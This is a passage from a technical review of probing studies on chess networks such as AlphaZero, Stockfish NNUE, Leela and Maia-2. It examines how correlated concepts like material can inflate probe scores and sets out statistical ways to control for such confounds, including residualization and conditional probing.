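A probe for mobility may rely partly on material even if the layer represents mobility separately from material. Kumar and colleagues proved a result of this kind for yes/no concepts. They assumed that some activations carry only the concept, that others carry only the correlated task, and that the concept activations alone allow perfect accuracy. Their proof also assumes a max-margin probe, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the task activations help to separate those examples, the probe gives these activations some weight because this widens the margin, even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

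Penalties on large weights can have a similar effect in regression. Suppose a probe for mobility reads two activations, one equal to mobility and the other equal to material, and the two correlate at 0.6. Ordinary least squares gives material a weight of zero. Ridge regression, which Pálsson and Björnsson used for NNUE, tends to spread weight over correlated activations. With a penalty of 0.5 on standardised activations, it gives mobility a weight of 0.60 and material a weight of 0.16. The absolute-value penalty that McGrath and colleagues used would leave material at zero in this example, but it could still give material some weight in a network that spreads mobility over many activations and keeps material in one.

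A probe can classify a yes/no concept perfectly while reading a mixture of the concept and a correlate. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *T* be the concept and *N* the correlate, each 0 or 1, and suppose the probe's score is *T* + 0.5*N*. Every position with the concept scores at least 1 and every position without it scores at most 0.5, so the score separates the two groups perfectly. But the score also changes when only the correlate changes.

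Klein then measured the effect in two language models. In one test, probes were trained to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and in 90% of the training reviews the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service. For one of the models, Klein examined the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. Rewriting only the remarks about food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. Accuracy didn't reliably predict which probes shifted most. When Klein trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the systematic shift became much smaller but didn't always vanish.

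Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and deliberately built incorrect concept vectors. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each object, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then collected 50 false positives, images without the object that the probe had classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object, so none of its training images contained the object it was supposed to detect.

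The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on test images and the misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for an object pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). The vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

We can't conclude that correlates account for 24 of the 31 points above chance. The false positives were selected using the ordinary probe, so they contain whatever it responds to, and some of that may be part of the object's normal appearance, such as the wheels on a lorry mistaken for a car. The training sets were also very small relative to the number of activations. All 148 objects were perfectly separable in training, so many different directions would have fit the training data equally well.

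In a more direct test from the same study, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.829 to 0.551. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started lower, at 0.633, but fell only to 0.590. The network may handle these unnatural images badly, which could explain some of the drop. But the much smaller drop for the outline-trained probes suggests that most of the ordinary probes' drop came from their reliance on the background.

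## What probes trained on ordinary positions reported

The most detailed probe scores for chess concepts come from AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues computed concept labels and activations for every position in 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicates. For each probe, they randomly drew 100,000 positions to train it, 30,000 to choose its penalty and 30,000 to test it. Balancing cut the training set for yes/no concepts to as few as 50,363 positions. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, at checkpoints spread over a million training steps, and did the same for a second AlphaZero trained from a different random start.

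The probes scored very similarly on the two networks, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run. But this agreement doesn't rule out a correlated concept, which would help the probes equally in both networks.

McGrath and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by position, not by game. The training set has one position per game on average, so if all games were equally long, about 63% of test positions would share a game with at least one training position. Positions from the same game would usually be many moves apart, so the overlap probably inflated the scores only slightly.

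### AlphaZero's scores

Probes predict Stockfish 8's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. The r² is very low at first, starts to climb after 16,000 steps and levels off at about 128,000.

Stockfish's total score is probably the easiest of the complex labels to predict through a correlate, though McGrath and colleagues call the probe's accuracy on it surprising. AlphaZero trains its network to estimate who will win, and the total is Stockfish's estimate of much the same thing. A layer that encoded only material might also predict the total quite well, since material accounts for more than half of the variation in a later version of the handcrafted total.

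For the individual concepts, the study plots the scores by layer and training step and describes the main patterns in words:

| Concept | Score across the layers of the trained network |
|---|---|
| Simple piece count, one side | High at every layer, and already high on the raw input and before training |
| Simple piece count, difference | Appears only after training and rises with depth |
| Stockfish's material term | Peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |
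| Imbalance | Peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Threats | Relatively low; rises over the first layers, then drops sharply |
| Can the opponent capture the queen? | Rises over the first layers to a high value |
| Could the opponent mate at once if given the move? | Rises throughout the network to a high value |

(In one place the study describes the material term that drops as the difference in piece counts, but the name it uses there is the one its concept list gives to Stockfish's middlegame material term.)

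The discussion gives no r² for mobility, king safety or space, the concepts most exposed to confounding by correlated concepts. It says only that many of the higher-level concepts become predictable from some layers at around 32,000 steps. Even if someone computed how much these three overlap with their correlates in the ChessBase positions, there would be no stated score to compare with the result.

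The patterns in the table still tell us something. Suppose a probe detects a concept *c* only through a correlate *m*, and the two correlate at ρ. The scores at layer *l* then satisfy

$$r^2_c(l) = \rho^2\, r^2_m(l)$$

Two concepts that probes detect through the same correlate should therefore rise and fall together, in a fixed ratio. The score for mate threats rises throughout the network while the score for Stockfish's threats term falls, so a single shared correlate can't explain both. (One score is a rescaled accuracy and the other an r², but they should at least move in the same direction.)

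Threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material term all peak early and then drop, so this argument doesn't separate them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it or store it in a nonlinear form. The three probes may also share a source. All three labels depend on exactly which pieces are on the board, and the early layers may simply expose the individual pieces more clearly than later ones do.

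McGrath and colleagues conclude from the mate-threat score that the network looks at least one move ahead. But positions with a mate threat usually have an exposed king with enemy pieces nearby, so even with balancing, a probe that found only those simpler features would beat guessing by an unknown margin.

The one-sided piece count and the difference between the two sides' counts are both exact linear functions of the raw input, so a probe without a penalty could predict both perfectly. The sparse probe predicts only the one-sided count well. McGrath and colleagues infer that the penalty lets it use only a small part of the input, but this leaves open how it predicts one side's material so well.

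A probe for White's total material may be detecting game phase. White starts with 39 points of material and loses most of them over a long game. AlphaZero's input includes a move counter, and what occupies a few home squares also reveals a good deal about how far the game has gone. These clues help predict White's total but are almost no help in predicting which side is ahead.

The penalty may also contribute. In the study's printed formula, multiplying a label by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten, and one side's material varies much more than the difference between the two sides. The penalty was therefore effectively milder for the one-sided count, unless the researchers rescaled the labels first, which they don't mention. For the same reason, scores for labels with different spreads are hard to compare.

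### What the AlphaZero controls test

McGrath and colleagues' random target is a new random number for each position. It correlates with nothing on the board, so a probe will fail to predict it whether the probe's successes on other targets come from the concepts themselves or from their correlates.

A stricter control would be a made-up target, built by mixing material with random noise until the result correlates with material as strongly as mobility does. Representing this target would not help the network play, but a probe could still predict part of it from a layer that encodes material. If the mobility probe scored no better than a probe for this target, its score would not be evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond material.

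The raw-input control can't rule out a correlate that the network computes and stores compactly. The early checkpoints show what a probe can get from a barely trained network. The probe for Stockfish's total scores very low on them, so random features alone don't produce the later result. But training also teaches the network about material and who is winning. Many concepts start to become predictable at around 32,000 steps. The network may have learned many things at once, or just one thing, such as which side is ahead, that correlates with most of the difference terms.

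Another experiment in the same study shows how easily ordinary games create false associations. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces vary together with single activations. One first-layer activation responds when d3, e3 and f3 are occupied and the six squares in front of them are empty. The layer's structure means this activation receives information only from the 3×3 block around e4. It still varies with the presence of rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern occurs mostly in certain openings, before the rooks have moved.

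In this case the architecture proves that the association comes from the data. The same argument doesn't work for a probe on a deep layer, because activations there can depend on the whole board.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the problem of confounders. They suggest changing the position or using instrumental variables (a statistical method that uses an outside source of variation), but add that many chess concepts would remain entangled. In the preprint, they claimed that many concepts can be "reliably" reconstructed from the network's representation, but in the journal version they changed "reliably" to "at least in part".

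*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), which applies the method to Leela Chess Zero, defines the detected presence of a concept as the probe's accuracy corrected for guessing. Under that definition, a layer that encodes only a correlate of a concept still counts as containing the concept to some degree.

A probing study can do more to control for confounds, as *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does for the board game Hex. It probes an AlphaZero network for patterns such as the bridge, in which two stones can be joined in either of two ways. Its boards without a pattern match the statistics of those with it, except that the stones that would form the pattern are placed randomly, so a probe can't succeed by counting stones.

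### What AlphaZero's largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the test positions whose squared errors were above the 99.95th percentile, which would be about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up anything for it.

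This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint tried. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Even if White could take the queen in half of all positions, which is far too high an estimate, the probability that 12 unrelated positions would all have this property is 1 in 4,096.

The disagreement comes from a difference between the engines. As the Alignment Forum post *ASoT Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* explains, Stockfish's handcrafted score ignores captures available on the next move, because the engine's search would normally deal with them. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange of queens, so its evaluation has to account for a queen that is about to be captured.

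The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, but it responded to something that score largely leaves out. The simplest explanation is that it relied on AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning, which agrees with Stockfish's score in most positions but differs sharply when a queen is hanging. This is probably the best direct evidence that a probe on a real chess network has picked up a correlate of its label.

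We can't expect the same inspection to expose every correlate. A queen is worth nine pawns, so a queen capture that the label doesn't count produces a very large error. A correlate that causes an error of only half a pawn would never reach the top 15.

Averaging a probe's errors wouldn't necessarily reveal the confound. If a mobility probe uses only material, and predicts mobility from it as well as possible, its errors are the part of mobility that doesn't correlate with material. A researcher who checked would find no correlation between the errors and material, even though the probe used only material.

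### Stockfish's small network

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the NNUE network of Stockfish 14.1 for the terms of that engine's handcrafted evaluation and several simpler yes/no concepts. They chose the ridge penalty from ten values between 0.01 and 1,000, split their 100,000 positions into five parts and tested on each part in turn. As a control, they compared the network's encoded input with its first hidden layer.

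Every concept tested was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. The score rose the most for "winnable", an adjustment that lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win. It more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed.

Since r² can't exceed 1, a fourfold rise means the score on the input was low, at most 0.25. A correlated concept could also explain part of the gain. A term that scales down an advantage can be large only when one side has an advantage, and its sign depends on which side that is. A probe could therefore partly predict the term from a layer that encodes just who is ahead and roughly how many pieces are left.

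The gains may also have causes other than learned concepts. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix and then clips the results. Any linear function of the numbers before clipping is also a linear function of the input, so the multiplication can't by itself raise the best possible linear score. The gain must come from the clipping or from the difficulty of fitting the input probe. The encoded input has tens of thousands of features, most zero in any one position, and 100,000 positions may be too few to estimate so many weights well. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network is learning to represent the concepts, but some of the improvement may only mean that the network has compressed the input into a form that is easier to fit.

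The result for space may be flat because the input already makes space about as predictable as it can be for a linear probe, or because the network doesn't use Stockfish's definition of space. Pálsson and Björnsson favour the second explanation and describe space as the least important concept, although three others rank lower in their own importance figures.

King safety scored low, and so did threats when the positions were divided by the number of pieces left. For king safety, the earlier explanation that NNUE judges attacks in its own way seems better supported than the explanation that it lacks the concept. If NNUE encodes material well, as it appears to, the low score also implies that the difference terms for material and king safety can't overlap very much in these positions. Nobody appears to have drawn this conclusion from the NNUE results, and it depends on the ridge probe fitting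 well.

### Leela and the most extreme positions

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) wanted to use concept vectors to improve chess commentary written by a language model. They planned to tell the model which concepts a move had changed most.

The researchers scored 200,000 positions from the online chess site Lichess with Stockfish 8. For each concept, they labelled the top 5% of positions positive and the bottom 5% negative, 10,000 of each. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, on the last layer before the outputs of a Leela network.

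The average accuracy over 21 concepts was 91%. The table below lists the main concepts. The last column extends the earlier calculation for extreme groups and is not from the study. Assuming normally distributed values, it gives the correlation at which a probe that reads only a correlate would match the accuracy for White (or for the difference term).

| Concept | Accuracy reported by Kim and colleagues | Correlation sufficient for that accuracy |
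|---|---|---|
| Material (difference) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Imbalance (difference) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Mobility, White / Black | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.77 |
| King safety, White / Black | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Threats, White / Black | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Space, White / Black | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.77 is high, but lower than the 0.83 that Slater found between mobility and control of space. Game phase is an obvious possible confound for the one-sided terms, since a classifier could separate most of the extreme positions by counting pieces.

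Space is the most doubtful result, even though its accuracy is perfect to two decimal places. The Rust engine described earlier seems to stop scoring space once the total value of the pieces falls below a threshold. If Stockfish 8 does the same, all positions below the threshold have a space score of zero. These surely make up more than 5% of the Lichess positions, so the entire negative group would consist of zeros, most or all from positions with few pieces. The classifier would then only have to distinguish full boards from emptier ones.

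Accuracy was lowest for White's queen term, at 74%, and imbalance, at 80%. The published precision and recall imply that the imbalance classifier labelled about a third of the low-scoring positions as high. If a single correlate had separated every concept's extremes almost perfectly, these scores would have been higher, so there was no such correlate. But the queen term depends on details of the queen's position and imbalance compares the two sides' pieces, so neither has to depend much on how many pieces are left.

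Kim and colleagues conclude from the 91% average accuracy that Leela effectively identifies and uses the concepts. Accuracy on extreme positions doesn't establish either claim, and they report no test of the classifiers on ordinary positions or on positions matched for piece count.

The weakness may do limited harm to commentary. In a human evaluation of 50 moves, comments written with the concept vectors scored 0.60 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.43 for comments written with the engine's evaluation alone. Errors about tactical or immediate advantages fell from 40% to 26%. Errors about positional or long-term advantages didn't fall (28% with the vectors, 26% without), although concepts such as space and mobility ought to help most with these. With only 50 moves, this is weak evidence at best. Still, if the space vector mainly tracks the number of pieces, an ordinary capture will look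 like a change in space, and the language model may be prompted to comment on the wrong concept.

### The same positions at different ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The network adjusts its prediction to the rating the user gives, which falls into one of 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 or more. Jiao and colleagues asked whether Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it represents less about the position or because it makes different use of what it represents.

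Of the 172 yes/no concepts written for the study, 128 concern a single square, for example whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The rest cover king and queen safety, forks, pins and features such as the bishop pair. One concept covers a king with five or more attacked squares next to it, but none covers total material, mobility or space.

For each concept, sparse logistic probes were trained on the activations after each of the network's two transformer blocks, using up to 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative positions. The average test accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the stated rating; for a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 rating bands was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating averaged about 95.5% accuracy at the others. Even probes trained at the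 highest rating and tested at the lowest were right about 93% of the time.

The positions, labels and network weights are the same at every rating, so the correlations between concepts are also the same. If accuracy had dropped at low ratings, Jiao and colleagues could have attributed the drop to the network's activations rather than to a different mix of games.

However, the design doesn't show whether the probes are reading the concept or a correlate. A correlate that gives a probe 96% accuracy at one rating can do the same at every rating. Transfer between ratings suggests that the probes read much the same thing each time, but it doesn't show which. In principle, the network could lose a concept at low ratings without any fall in probe accuracy, provided that it kept the correlate.

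For the 128 square concepts, there is a very simple correlate, namely whether the right side has a piece on the square at all. Every positive example has one. If a side has 11 pieces and pawns left, it occupies 11 of the 64 squares, or about 17%, so on average around 83% of the negative examples will have no such piece. A probe that detected only the presence of a piece would then be right about 91% of the time:

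$$\tfrac12\,(100\% + 83\%) \approx 91\%$$

The figure of 11 is an assumption, and accuracy would vary from square to square. If the square concepts score close to the overall average of 96%, this correlate could account for about 41 of the 46 percentage points above guessing. Taking negative examples only from positions with a piece on the same square would remove this confound.

The network's design also makes a stable score less surprising. A convolutional encoder turns the board into tokens without using the rating. The rating enters only in the two transformer blocks, which add their results to the encoder's output, so anything the encoder computes about threats can pass through at every rating. Probing the encoder's output would show how much of the 96% was there before the rating had any influence.

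Jiao and colleagues also restricted their analysis to positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the engine's best move at higher ones. In 93.6% of these, the high-rated move deals with at least one of the 172 concepts that the low-rated move does not. This selection suits their question about skill, but the positions are much more tactical than ordinary ones, so the correlations among threats, forks and exposed kings may be unusual.

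The main conclusion has stronger support than probe accuracy. For each of 71 concepts, the researchers kept the activations fixed and retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of positions in which the network chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the final layer only on activations from the highest rating still gave 80.0%. The low-rating activations therefore contain enough information to find most of the best moves.

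It is less clear that this information consists of the 71 concepts. At all but the lowest ratings, a final layer retrained for one concept performed worse than the original layer on positions selected for other concepts. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each layer learned to act on its own concept. But each layer was trained only on positions in which the best move dealt with that concept. It could have learned what usually works in those positions, such as moving the piece on e4, without using the exact balance of attackers and defenders.

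In another experiment, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Amplifying the features that best predicted a concept's label raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. These features clearly affect play, but the researchers chose them by their association with the label, so features for a correlated concept would also have qualified.

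## Partialling out the other concepts

To partial out the other concepts from mobility, the researcher fits a regression that predicts mobility from them, subtracts the prediction from the mobility label, and trains the probe on the remainder, called the residual. The probe then can't score well by relying on material, because the residual excludes everything that material predicts.

Suppose White is a knight ahead, and a material lead of that size usually comes with a mobility lead of 45 points (the figures are invented). If White's mobility lead is only 20, the residual is −25. A probe on a layer that encodes only material could detect the extra knight, but not that White's pieces are unusually cramped.

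### The procedure for mobility

The other concepts in the regression are the controls. For mobility, they might be material, space, king safety and game phase.

1. Assign whole games to either a training set or a test set.
2. In the training positions, regress the mobility label *c* on the control labels **x**, and record the constant *a* and the coefficients **b**.
3. In every position, including the test positions, use those same numbers to compute the residual *u* = *c* − *a* − **b**·**x**.
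4. Train a linear probe to predict *u* from the activations in the training positions.
5. Compute r² on the test positions, with *u* in place of *c*.

The denominator of r² is now the variance of the residual, so a score of 0.5 means that the probe explains half of the variance in mobility that the controls don't explain. A layer that encodes only the controls should score about zero, however strongly they correlate with mobility.

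The researcher has to choose the probe's penalty again because the residual varies less than the original label. With an overlap of 0.70, the residual has 55% of the label's standard deviation. For a probe that penalises absolute weights, this has the same effect as raising the penalty by about 83%. The residual is still a function of the board, so the researcher still needs to test the probe on the raw input and on an untrained network.

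Nobody appears to have published a chess probe that uses residuals. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on unadjusted concept labels. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) did the same, probing two agents for four concepts. Its positions came from games between the agents' own checkpoints, because small chess variants have no database of recorded games.

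*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) comes closer to partialling out other concepts. It sorts patterns of advantage, written as code, by concept, and counts a pattern that compares mobility at equal material as mobility only. However, this rule classifies code and doesn't test a network's activations.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures concepts without probes, by calculating how much the moves that each layer prefers would change a Stockfish term. The same confound can arise, since a capture changes both material and mobility. Researchers could partial out the change in material from the change in mobility across the available moves.

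### Removing the controls from the activations as well

A researcher can also regress each activation on the controls and keep the residuals. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* does the same with brain recordings, removing eight confounds from the signal at every magnetic sensor and time lag before decoding it.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains what this achieves. Suppose we use ordinary least squares to regress mobility on the controls *X* (including a constant) and the activations *Z* together:

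$$c = X\beta + Z\gamma + \varepsilon$$

The theorem states that we get the same weights γ if we regress the residual of *c* on the residuals of *Z*, each taken after regression on *X*. The errors ε are also the same. Now let the controls alone explain a share *R* of mobility's variance, and let the controls and activations together explain *T*. The controls leave 1 − *R* unexplained, and the combined regression leaves 1 − *T*. The regression of residuals on residuals therefore has

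$$r^2 = 1-\frac{1-T}{1-R} = \frac{T-R}{1-R} = q$$

Residualizing both the label and the activations measures *q* directly, whereas an ordinary probe score gives only a lower bound on it.

Residualizing only one of them can change the result. The table shows the scores for three imaginary layers when material is the only control and its correlation with mobility is 0.6.

| Residualized | Layer encodes only material | Layer encodes only mobility | Layer encodes both separately |
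|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Activations | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Label and activations | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Residualizing the label alone can make a real representation look weak. A layer that encodes mobility perfectly, and nothing else, scores only 0.64 under this method, because the probe would need a separate measure of material to subtract the part of mobility that material predicts. With an overlap of 0.70, the same layer would score 0.30.

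Residualizing both sides corresponds most closely to the separate-representation claim, but it is more vulnerable to poor controls, so both versions are worth reporting. "We controlled for material" could describe any of the last three rows. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors may write such a sentence when they haven't controlled for the variable.

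The theorem is exact only for ordinary least squares on a single set of positions. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, note that penalised regression doesn't guarantee that the weights reflect unique variance. A researcher who puts controls and activations into one penalised regression should at least leave the controls unpenalised.

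### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method for language models that needs no residuals. They train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtract the first score from the second. For mobility, the baseline would be the control labels. If the score is r² and the probes are linear, the gain is

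$$T-R = q\,(1-R)$$

With an overlap of 0.70, a gain of 0.15 means that the activations explain half of mobility's unique variance. A reader who doesn't know the overlap could easily dismiss this gain as small.

The subtraction is essential. Snoek and colleagues point out that adding confounds to the predictors doesn't control for them if the result is the overall fit, because extra predictors can only improve it. (Adding them does affect the individual weights, which joint regression relies on.)

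A more common comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the score of the activations alone. The AlphaZero study did this when it compared layers with the raw input. Hewitt and colleagues show how this comparison can mislead. Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not determine it. The representation would score below a baseline given the word, even though it supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

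The same can happen in chess. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes only the unique half of mobility, the layer and the controls each score 0.50, so the usual comparison gives zero. Conditional probing gives a gain of 0.50, which is all of the unique variance.

Hewitt and colleagues tested both comparisons on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, using their context-free word embeddings as the baseline. In ELMo, the common comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline disappeared. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the part missing from the embeddings lasted much longer. Conditioning didn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

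Probe scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material term also drop in AlphaZero's later layers. Conditional probing with the raw input as the baseline would show whether the network loses information it has computed about these concepts, or only information that a probe could easily read from the input.

Conditional probing also suits yes/no concepts, because it can compare the predicted probabilities of two logistic probes. Residuals are awkward for these concepts, since subtracting a regression's prediction from a label of 0 or 1 produces a target that is no longer yes or no.

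Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, propose controlling for confounds in a model's predictions instead of its inputs. They divide the model's performance into a part that the confounds can explain and a part independent of them. A chess researcher could take a probe's predictions on test positions and measure how much they add to the control labels in predicting the concept. Since these predictions are one linear function of the activations, the result can't exceed *q* for the whole layer, apart from sampling error. But the method requires only the saved predictions and the positions, so researchers could apply it to old probes without rerunning the network.

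### When a control misses part of what the network encodes

All of these methods assume that the material label captures whatever the layer encodes about material. Stockfish always gives the same position the same label, but the network may encode material differently. It might encode a simple piece count, for example, while the label also includes bonuses for the squares on which the pieces stand.

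Let *m* be the network's version, which has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with mobility. Let the researcher's label be *x* = *m* + *e*, where *e* is unrelated to both *m* and mobility and has a variance of 0.25. The label's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from *m*, is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Regressing mobility on *x* gives a coefficient of 0.6/1.25 = 0.48. The residual *c* − 0.48*x* has a variance of 0.712, and its covariance with *m* is 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. It should have been zero. A probe on a layer that contains only *m* therefore gets

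$$r^2 = \frac{0.12^2}{0.712} \approx 0.02$$

If the researcher residualizes the activations too, *m* becomes *m* − 0.8*x*, which has a variance of only 0.2. The covariance is still 0.12, so the false score is five times as large:

$$r^2 = \frac{0.12^2}{0.2 \times 0.712} \approx 0.10$$

The false score for other values, where ρ is the correlation between mobility and *m*, and α the reliability, is ρ²(1 − α)²/(1 − αρ²) with a residualized label, and ρ²(1 − α)/(1 − αρ²) with both residualized:

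| Correlation ρ | Reliability α | False r², label only | False r², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false association remained after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

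A larger sample makes a small false association easier to detect, so collecting more data doesn't help. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can wrongly detect a unique contribution 76% of the time, given 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4. Even at a reliability of 0.8, the error rate is 25%. In a test set of 30,000 independent chess positions, a false r² of 0.02 would be about 25 standard errors above zero. The size of the score is a better guide than statistical significance, which is almost useless in this setting.

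Under the formulas, if material correlates with mobility at 0.6 and both sides are residuals, a control with a reliability of 0.8 could produce a score of 0.10. A score of 0.30 would need a reliability of about 0.24, which is implausibly low for a material label.

Better controls also reduce the problem. Ten controls, the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens on each side, cover every version of material that gives each type of piece a fixed value. A researcher can add Stockfish's material term to account for placement. Space and king safety are harder to control for because nobody has a similarly complete list of the ways a network might encode them.

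### Relationships that aren't straight lines

Linear regression removes only the part of mobility that varies linearly with the controls. Slater found that mobility rises and then falls over the game, so a linear control for game phase leaves much of this variation in the residual. A probe could then predict the residual from a layer that has separate activations for openings, middlegames and endgames but doesn't represent mobility.

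Adding game phase as a linear control removes almost nothing from difference terms, but the relationship between these terms may still depend on phase. For example, an extra rook may add more mobility on an open board than on a crowded one. To account for this, the regression needs to include the product of phase and the material difference.

In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) suggest adding powers of the confounds or using a flexible model such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They warn that an overly powerful model will also fit chance patterns, and may then remove signal unrelated to the confound. Chess researchers can largely avoid this because labels are easy to produce, so they could fit the control model on millions of positions from games that they don't use for the probe.

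A nonlinear probe creates a further risk if the researcher has residualized the activations linearly. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage*, using a dataset about whether bank customers would take out a term deposit. They treated the correct answer as the confound and regressed it out of every input, which should have made prediction harder. Instead, a small decision tree improved from 0.75 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they first shuffled the inputs to remove any real information, the score still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, because the regression had put the answer into the inputs.

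This can happen when an input has only a few possible values. Subtracting a slightly different average for each group leaves each group with slightly different numbers, which a decision tree can use to tell the groups apart. Hamdan and colleagues found the same effect when they tried to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised performance from 0.71 to 0.86. With depression as the only confound, even shuffled inputs gave 0.84.

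They found no evidence of such leakage with linear models, so linear chess probes are probably safe from it. The small neural network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* would be at risk if someone residualized its inputs, because it applies a nonlinear function to combinations of activations. NNUE's clipped activations would be especially unsuitable for a nonlinear probe with residualized inputs, because clipping sets some of them to exactly zero, and subtracting the regression's prediction turns each zero into a linear function of material and the other controls.

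Hamdan and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs, removing the confounds and checking whether the model still beats guessing. This check missed the leakage in one of their simulations, so passing it doesn't prove there was no leakage.

### Fitting the controls on the training positions

The procedure fits its coefficients on the training positions alone because including the test positions can bias the score. Snoek and colleagues predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, many of their classifiers did worse than guessing. In simulations where the inputs were noise, accuracy could fall to 0% with 1,000 inputs and a confound that perfectly matched the target.

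An accuracy of 0% is as strange as 100%, since reversing every answer would give a perfect score. This happens because regressing out the confound on the whole dataset makes each input's correlation with it exactly zero across that dataset. If the confound matches the target, an input that correlates positively with the target in the training data must correlate negatively in the test data. Estimating the regression coefficients on the training data alone brought accuracy back to 50% for noise and to plausible values above chance for the scans.

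Snoek and colleagues expect the same bias when researchers regress a confound out of a continuous target, and a mobility label is continuous. The bias would probably be tiny with four controls and 100,000 positions, but it could matter more with a few hundred positions or a very flexible control model.

*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that fitting on the training data estimates performance on new people more accurately, but its results were mixed when the test data came from a different dataset. Suppose material and mobility correlate at 0.6 in one chess database and 0.8 in another, with the same spreads. If a researcher uses the coefficient from the first database but trains a new probe on the second, a layer that contains only material scores 0.10. Researchers should therefore refit the controls whenever the source of positions changes.

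### Removing part of the concept itself

Chyzhyk and colleagues tested confound regression on brain scans from 626 people in CamCan and 9,302 in UK Biobank. They fitted the regression on the training data only. The table gives the average prediction errors, with models trained on shuffled targets as the baseline for guessing.

| Target and confound | No control | Confound removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
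| Age, controlling for head motion (CamCan) | 6.17 | 9.30 | 15.79 |
| Fluid intelligence, controlling for age (CamCan) | 4.10 | 5.59 | 6.04 |
| Age, controlling for head motion (UK Biobank) | 4.82 | 8.23 | 7.12 |

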